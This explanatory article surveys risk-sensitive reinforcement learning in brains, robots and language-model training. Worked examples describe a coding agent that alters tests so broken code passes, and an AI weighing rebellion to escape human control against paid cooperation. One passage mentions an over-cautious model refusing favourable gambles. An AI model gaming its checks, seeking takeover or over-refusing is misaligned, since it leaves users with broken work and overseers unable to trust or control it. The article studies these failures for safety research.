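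The striatum, a deeper region that receives many dopamine signals, may store the learned distribution. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues trained mice to associate odours with water. Some odours predicted exactly 4 microlitres, others predicted 2 or 6 with equal probability, and others predicted nothing. Each distribution had two odours, so the researchers could separate responses to the distribution from responses to a particular smell.

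Across nearly 14,000 striatal neurons, activity patterns were more alike for two odours with the same reward distribution than for two that shared only the mean. Destroying dopamine inputs on one side of the brain before training weakened the coding of variance on that side but left coding of the mean intact. D1 striatal neurons seemed to represent mainly the upper tail of the distribution, and D2 neurons the lower tail. Switching either type on or off with light changed the mice's licking roughly as the model predicted.

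Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these findings. Lowet and colleagues note that the dopamine data have other possible explanations, and that some researchers doubt that the brain encodes value probabilistically at all. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, shows that the asymmetry could arise because neural responses level off as rewards grow. This leveling off could be how the brain implements distributional learning, but it can also explain differences in risk preference without separate learning rates.

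Some of the variety among dopamine neurons may have other purposes. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found that different populations carry different mixtures of information about reward and behaviour. Research described by the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) suggests that dopamine neurons represent when a reward may arrive as well as how large it may be.

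Even if the brain learns return distributions, an agent that also learns them may not share human preferences, because preferences depend on how the brain or agent uses the distribution. QR-DQN, for example, learns a distribution but chooses actions only by its mean. In the experiment by Lowet and colleagues, the striatum distinguished a fixed reward from a variable one, yet the mice licked equally before both. In the first task of Muller and colleagues, monkeys chose between different chances of the same reward and picked the higher chance 98% of the time, as an agent with almost any attitude to risk would. Both experiments tested how neurons represent rewards, and neither required the animals to weigh a higher average reward against the risk of a rare disaster.

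### Learning a risk attitude from behaviour

A designer could also try to infer people's preferences from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains a person's recorded actions. Most methods assume that the person maximises average return, so they have to explain caution through the reward. If a driver never overtakes on a bend, such a method may infer that the driver dislikes overtaking.

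Some earlier methods allowed for risk aversion but still assumed that each action has a fixed reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a distribution of rewards for each state and action. Their method looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's return distribution is better than the agent's at every level, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the demonstrator's and the agent's returns are at most z, the method minimises:

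∫ max(F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0) dz

The method penalises the learned rewards wherever they make the demonstrator more likely than the agent to get a low return. The agent then updates its policy to maximise a risk measure, usually CVaR at 0.05, under the learned rewards.

In a small grid, a cautious demonstrator chose between a corner with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward, and went to the reliable corner in nine of ten episodes. The method identified both corners as rewarding and the second corner's reward as variable. A Bayesian method that matches only average returns missed the variability.

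Wu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots with random penalties for risky movement. HalfCheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when it ran too fast. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by an expert agent trained to maximise CVaR, and the table gives average returns:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
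| Method of Wu and colleagues | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Direct copying of actions | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE, which assumes a risk-neutral expert | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |

The method nearly matched the expert on all three robots. But the researchers had chosen the risk measure in advance, and it was the same kind as the expert's. They report that other measures also work if they are not too far from the demonstrator's real preference, but with human demonstrators the designer doesn't know that preference. The result was weaker in a test on real mice, where average rewards inferred from the animals' movements had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their measured dopamine levels.

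A deeper difficulty is that a risk attitude, a reward function or a belief about probabilities can explain the same choice. Suppose someone picks the certain 10 of action A over action B, with its 5% chance of −20. They may be maximising CVaR at level 0.1. They may instead be maximising the mean, but either regard the loss as equivalent to −30, which lowers B's average to 9.9, or keep the loss at −20 and believe that its probability is 10%.

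The explanations predict different choices in new situations. If the chance of loss fell to 1% and the person knew this, someone maximising CVaR at 0.1 would still choose A, because B's CVaR would be 8.8. Someone maximising the mean would switch to B, even if they counted the loss as −30. An agent that had inferred the wrong explanation could therefore match the person's choices perfectly until the odds changed.

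Experiments can help distinguish these explanations by varying the odds and the size of the loss separately, but ordinary records of behaviour seldom contain such variation. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their method recovers a person's one true reward function, and they leave learning the risk measure to future work.

### Copying, averaging or correcting human attitudes

The case for copying a user's risk preferences is strongest when the user bears the whole risk. A patient can reasonably accept a slightly worse average result to avoid a small chance of paralysis, and an agent that overrode this choice would be serving someone else's preferences.

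But exact copying would reproduce choices that people might regret. Under the prospect theory formulas above, a 5% chance of gaining 100 is worth as much as a certain 7.8, although its mean is 5. An agent with those preferences would turn down a certain 7 to take the gamble, and after 1,000 such decisions it would be 2,000 worse off on average. The designer would also have to decide which behaviour to copy, since the same person may overweight a 1% risk after reading about it and ignore it after 50 uneventful trials.

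Averaging people's attitudes to risk can produce a choice that few of them want. Suppose 100 people share an agent that must choose between A and B. Ninety-seven want the highest mean, and three want the highest CVaR at 0.1. If the agent averages their scores, B gets 0.97 × 10.4 + 0.03 × (−4) = 9.97, which is lower than A's score, so the agent picks A even though 97 people prefer B. A majority vote would select B but expose the other three to a risk they reject. Designers face a similar choice when human raters disagree about a language model's answers.

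Correcting people's attitudes to risk is easiest to justify when they have the facts wrong. If someone ignores a hazard because they have never encountered it, the agent can use the true probability and still respect how bad that person considers the outcome.

The distinction isn't always clear, however. A person who treats a stated 1% risk as 3.6% may be misjudging it, or may reasonably doubt the figure. Similarly, an agent that treated people's caution in the multiplicative session as a bias and maximised average wealth instead would leave most of them poorer.

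None of these approaches settles how much risk an agent may impose on other people. A passenger may accept a higher chance of a crash to arrive sooner, but a pedestrian on the same road has not agreed to that risk. Designers therefore need a limit on harm to bystanders that does not depend on the user's attitude to risk.

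## Language models: distributions of reward and cost in training

Developers of language models have to combine many people's attitudes in practice, because they train one model on the judgements of many raters. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise:

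E[r(x,y)] − β × KL

Here r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and those of the reference model it was trained from, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

The language model is the agent, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text. The environment is deterministic, since the next state is just the longer text. Papers on risk in language models therefore study several different distributions. Raters' opinions of a joke may vary widely, however many people rate it. The score of an answer to an unusual question may be uncertain only because few people have compared it with other answers. Rewards vary widely across a model's answers if it usually answers well but occasionally produces abuse, even if everyone agrees on each score. Finally, a critic can predict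 the distribution of future reward after each token, which is a return distribution in the usual sense.

### Disagreement among raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns when raters differ in ways that the data do not record. It proves that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another.

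Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of students come from richer families and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying, so they lose 1 each when it is included. The other 20% gain 20 each from it. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers without it. Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much, so the data would look the same if the poorer students gained only 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of an answer from such data.

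Their alternative makes the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer, either as a bell curve or as probabilities for a set of evenly spaced scores, much as C51 does. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

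| Reward model | Comparisons used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

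Learning a distribution raised the jailbreak rate when the model ranked answers by their means. The improvement came from ranking them by a low quantile. Suppose a harmful answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 on both. The harmful answer has the higher mean (1 versus 0), but its low quantiles are close to −4, so ranking by a low quantile puts the refusal first.

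These figures describe reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues did not use to train a chatbot. Scoring answers by a low quantile also penalises any disagreement among raters, so it could lower the score of a useful answer on a divisive subject as much as that of a dangerous answer. At the 1% level, a very small minority of raters can almost veto an answer.

### Too few comparisons

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty that comes from limited data. It treats comparisons as votes. Suppose one answer has won 3 of 4 comparisons and another has won 75 of 100. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives the first answer a 67% chance of winning its next comparison, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. It gives the second about a 75% chance, with a standard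 deviation of 4 points. The method builds such estimates into a reward model that outputs a mean and a spread, trains a quantile critic on rewards sampled from that model, and optimises static CVaR with Lim and Malik's tracked target.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on a dataset of safety comparisons. They tested the models on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm and used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the answers. They report that their method led to fewer harmful answers than ordinary RLHF. But the test measured how often one method's answer beat another's, not how often a model caused harm. GPT-4o also ranked safety above quality, so a model could win by evading questions.

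An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot provides clearer evidence about what each part of the method contributes. The robot had to reach a goal, and Xu and colleagues counted the steps it spent in a risky area:

| Version | Average reward | Risky steps per episode | Risky steps in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar critic | −1,815 | 58 | 219 |
| Distributional critic | −1,583 | 69 | 289 |
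| Full method, but maximising the mean | −1,768 | 53 | 210 |
| Full method with CVaR | −1,896 | 22 | 125 |

Adding only a distributional critic raised the average reward but increased the time in danger. The risk measure more than halved that time, though it lowered the average reward.

In language models, the method relies on harmful answers being rare in the data, which makes their estimated reward uncertain. However, an original and excellent answer may be just as rare, and CVaR would penalize it too. If raters often approved a certain kind of harmful answer, its estimated reward would not look uncertain.

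### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

If developers know which comparisons concern harm, they can score harm separately from helpfulness from the start. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. It then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. As with cost limits for robots, the average can stay below the limit even if there is rare but severe harm.

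Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole distributions. Their method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. Since dominance either holds or fails, RAD trains towards a condition that can improve gradually:

∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

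Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) are the two models' costs at quantile level q, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w(q) can be equal for all quantiles or larger for the highest costs. RAD needs no critic, because it samples answers, scores them with the cost model and calculates the quantiles directly.

The condition adds up the new model's improvements at the quantiles where it is better but ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's answers cost −12 in 99% of cases and 500 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which meets the κ of 10 used by Chittepu and colleagues. The average cost is −6.88, which is above the limit of −10 they set for Safe RLHF. Even with all the weight on the costliest tenth of answers, as for CVaR, the left side is 10.8 and the new model passes. The guarantee that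 RAD lowers a risk measure by κ therefore holds only if the new model is no worse at any quantile with weight. Chittepu and colleagues say these violations usually approach zero by the end of training. In their experiments, every version of RAD improved on the reference model by its own risk measure.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the BeaverTails dataset, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. Each method had three training runs. The cost model judged the share of safe answers on test prompts, and the reward model judged helpfulness. For HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harm, GPT-4o-mini decided which of two answers was less harmful, with ties making up the rest:

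| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench: less / more harmful than Safe RLHF | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 40% | Similar |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 32% | Lower |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 25% | Lower |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34% / 29% | Lower |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 25% / 26% | Similar |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% / 21% | Similar |
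| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 20% | Similar |

Before any reinforcement learning, 45% of answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF reduced this to 7%, and the best versions of RAD reduced it to 3% or 4%, so Safe RLHF achieved most of the improvement. RAD uses a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, but the version of RAD with equal weights uses the same algorithm as the other versions and did no better than Safe RLHF. RAD's further gain therefore probably comes from emphasising high costs.

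Training and evaluation used the same cost model, so some of the improvement may come from answers that exploit the model's mistakes. The HarmBench results are more convincing because the judge was independent. They support the power and exponential weights, but the lead for CVaR is smaller than the variation between training runs. Neither test measured how severe the worst answers were, although controlling severe harm is the main reason to look beyond the average.

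### The worst answers to each prompt

RAD pools the costs of answers to all prompts. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues instead calculate CVaR over different answers to the same prompt and then average over prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues introduced this objective in 2024. The choice matters when a model consistently fails on some prompts. Suppose every answer to one prompt in 100 scores −20, and every answer to the others scores 10. Because the answers to each prompt all score the same, the average of the separate CVaRs equals the mean, 9.7. Pooling all the answers gives a CVaR of −20 at level 0.01, which reflects only the answers to the failing prompt.

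Liu and colleagues' main addition is to make the risk level an input, much as the operator of the walking robot ANYmal can set how cautious it is. One trained model could then be very cautious when giving medical advice and less cautious in creative writing. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, a single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each risk level. Feeding the risk level into the network's parameters controlled the model's behaviour more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

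Methods that learn from sampled answers can correct only the failures that occur in the samples, and the rarest failures may never appear in them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a sampler to produce low-reward answers more often, much as CeSoR sampled dangerous conditions more often in simulators. This does not help with hazards that the reward model scores as harmless.

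### Distributions at each token

Some methods give the language model a distributional critic like those used in robotics and games. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to predict 200 quantiles of future reward after each token, which is meant to make training less sensitive to mistakes in the reward. The language model learns from the mean of these quantiles, so the method does not make the model's choice of words risk-averse.

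Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, using majority votes among the model's own answers as imperfect labels. Average accuracy on seven maths and science tests rose from 34.6% to 39.7%, while PPO, a standard method with a scalar critic, reached 34.7%. More than half of the advantage over PPO came from one contest with 30 problems. On dialogue tasks, the average rose from 86.3% to 86.8%, while PPO lowered it to 85.2%. The main results do not include rates of harm.

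The critic would also be a poor source of warnings. One term in its training loss penalises underestimating the mean but not overestimating it, and another penalises a lower tail that is wider than the target's but not one that is narrower. These terms are meant to suppress noise, but they also penalise the critic less for underestimating a real danger than for exaggerating one. *DFPO* (2026) likewise carries quantiles from token to token.

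*Q♯* (2025) has a stronger reason to learn a distribution. It learns the returns that the reference model would obtain and uses them to calculate the optimal values for the RLHF objective. For a token a that follows text s, this value is an exponential utility:

Q(s,a) = β log E_ref[exp(Z/β)]

Z is the reward that the reference model would eventually get after that token. Suppose β = 1, one opening leads to a certain reward of 5, and another leads to 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The uncertain opening has a mean reward of only 0.5 but a value of 7.0, so training favours it. The only randomness is in the model's own later tokens, which training also changes, so this preference is not reckless risk-seeking. The optimal model would follow the uncertain opening with an answer worth 10 about 99.9% of the time.

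Risk can also refer to the model's drift during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a version that applies CVaR or exponential utility to the drift from the reference model at each token. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, its two variants won 53.9% and 55.7% of comparisons after correcting for length. Similar token-level methods without the risk measure won 53.0% and 52.2%, and ordinary DPO won 44.7%.

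Lower drift helps preserve the reference model's abilities, but it can also preserve its dangerous behaviors. Zhang and colleagues say their method may not be fully effective for tasks such as moderating harmful content, and suggest combining risk measures with Safe RLHF for that purpose.

### A correct distribution of the wrong reward

All these methods depend on scores that may not measure what people want. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. An honest repair passes 95% of the time. The agent can also alter the tests so that any program passes, which leaves the user with broken code. The table gives the exact rewards, including a case where random audits catch 1% of altered tests and impose a penalty of 20:

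| Option | Mean reward | CVaR at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 9.5 | 0 |
| Altered tests, no audits | 10 | 10 |
| Altered tests, with audits | 9.7 | −20 |

Without audits, both a mean-greedy and a CVaR-greedy agent cheat. Using CVaR instead of the mean makes the problem worse, raising the advantage of cheating from 0.5 to 10, because the exploit always succeeds and honest work sometimes fails. A better critic would only estimate this advantage more accurately.

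With audits, the CVaR-greedy agent is honest, while the mean-greedy agent still cheats. So risk aversion can make rare inspections more effective, but only if someone has thought of the exploit, can detect it and includes the penalty in training.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined a different way for a wrong reward to mislead a model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as true usefulness plus an error, and ask whether the KL penalty can keep the error from dominating. This depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows.

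Suppose the reference model's rewards exceed a large value t with probability 1/t². A new model could copy the reference model but produce an answer with a reward of 1,000 in 1% of cases, which adds about 10 to the average reward. If an event has probability q under the reference model and the new model raises it to p, the KL penalty is roughly p log(p/q), which here is 0.09. Producing an answer with a reward of a million in one case out of 100,000 would also add about 10, but the penalty would fall to 0.00016. The new model's average reward can therefore be made arbitrarily high with almost no penalty, while nearly all its answers are no better than before. If the reference model's rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the penalty for reaching 1,000 in 1% of cases would be about 5,000.

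Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty instead leads to arbitrarily useful answers. They did not show that training will find the bad policies, and they note that a bounded reward would prevent the problem. CVaR at level 0.1 would also help in the example, because it ignores the best 90% of outcomes, including the rare huge rewards. It protects against rare, extreme errors in the upper tail but not against a reliable exploit like altering the tests.

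Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two open reward models. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were approximately normal. A search for text with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring text from that search in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about those models, but the rewards developers now use for coding agents and other complex tasks may have different tails. Light tails also don't rule out systematic errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness.

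### Being cautious about what the reward means

A possible reply is to apply risk aversion to the reward function itself. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete definition of it. The agent assumes the designer chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the training environment. It then considers every reward function that would explain this choice and picks a plan that does well even under unfavourable ones.

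The main example is a robot whose designer specified rewards for crossing grass and dirt to reach a target, but didn't think about lava. Because the training maps contained no lava, the stated reward does not reflect whether the designer would mind the robot crossing it. An ordinary agent optimizes the stated reward as written and may cross the lava, while the cautious agent goes around.

In the coding example, "reward passing tests" and "reward working code" fit the training record equally well if nobody altered the tests during training. An honest repair averages 9.5 under both goals. Altering the tests is worth 10 if only passing matters, but perhaps −20 if the code has to work. An agent that compares the lowest value of each option therefore chooses the honest repair. This works without audits because the agent is uncertain about the goal, not about what will happen.

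Distributional preference learning and the method of Xu and colleagues use a limited version of this idea, because their distributions describe the different scores that the same answer might deserve. RAD and Liu and colleagues' method measure how one fixed score varies across answers, so they assume that the score measures the right thing. Inverse reward design also fails if none of the candidate rewards includes what the designer cares about. It can also make an agent reject useful new plans, since something the designer never considered may be harmful or excellent.

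### Risk aversion about resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, addresses what developers could do if training has already produced an AI with the wrong goals. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it needs resources to pursue those goals. The proposal is to train AIs so that each additional dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them, and then to pay them for cooperating. Forethought recommends approximating the utility function:

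u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets its risk aversion. This utility function ranks gambles the same way as the exponential utility U_λ with λ = −α. At α = 0.01, the AI prefers a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. Since its utility u can never exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth more if 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which requires a payment of about $394. Forethought calculates that this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. An AI that maximised its expected resources would demand more than half the universe, even if it were sure of being paid.

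An AI that is too risk-averse might steal a small sum that it was almost certain to get instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment. If it is not risk-averse enough, cooperation is still possible but requires a larger payment, about $3.94 million at α = 0.000001.

Forethought's proposal would make an AI cautious about the resources it controls, whatever its final goals are, whereas risk aversion over reward makes it cautious about its training score. A CVaR objective over reward can therefore strengthen a model's preference for a reliable exploit. Forethought's proposal would not stop the coding agent from altering tests, since that brings the agent no extra resources, but it could make an agent with bad goals unwilling to risk a secure income on an attempt to take over. The proposal does not require a critic that learns return distributions.

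Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small stakes, so it must carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-8B. The risk aversion carried over partially, according to Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. Dhoot and colleagues instead trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave as if they always had a written description of a risk-averse character in front of them.

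They then presented the choices in unfamiliar ways, for example as part of a larger task or through a software tool. Averaged over these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked examples of gambles. On the Gemma models, training on examples worked as well as character training or better. One Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles that were worth taking under the target utility function, and all four models favoured immediate reward more than before. The stakes in these tests were hypothetical, so a model's answers may not predict what it would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

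Critics of the proposal object that risk aversion must override all of an AI's motives if it is to work in situations unlike any in training, so it could displace good motives as well as bad ones. An AI that cared about solving a safety problem might need to take risks to get resources for it, while one that worked mainly for payment might do good work only where its supervisors could check it. Rivals could also try to buy such an AI's cooperation, and an AI that declined to rebel today might wait until success was more likely.

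Defenders reply that the caution should apply only to the AI's own wealth. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their personal savings, yet their employers can reward them for taking sensible risks with the fund's money. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, and would rely on risk aversion only if that failed. Forethought presents risk aversion as this kind of backup, to be combined with other safeguards such as monitoring AIs and restricting what they can do. Some critics find this version more acceptable but would still prioritise giving the AI good motives.

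Even as a fallback, the defence may not stop an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed. If the AI with α = 0.01 were certain of receiving payments worth $800, it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Forethought accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident, and suggests using earlier deals with weaker AIs to learn how to align the more powerful ones.
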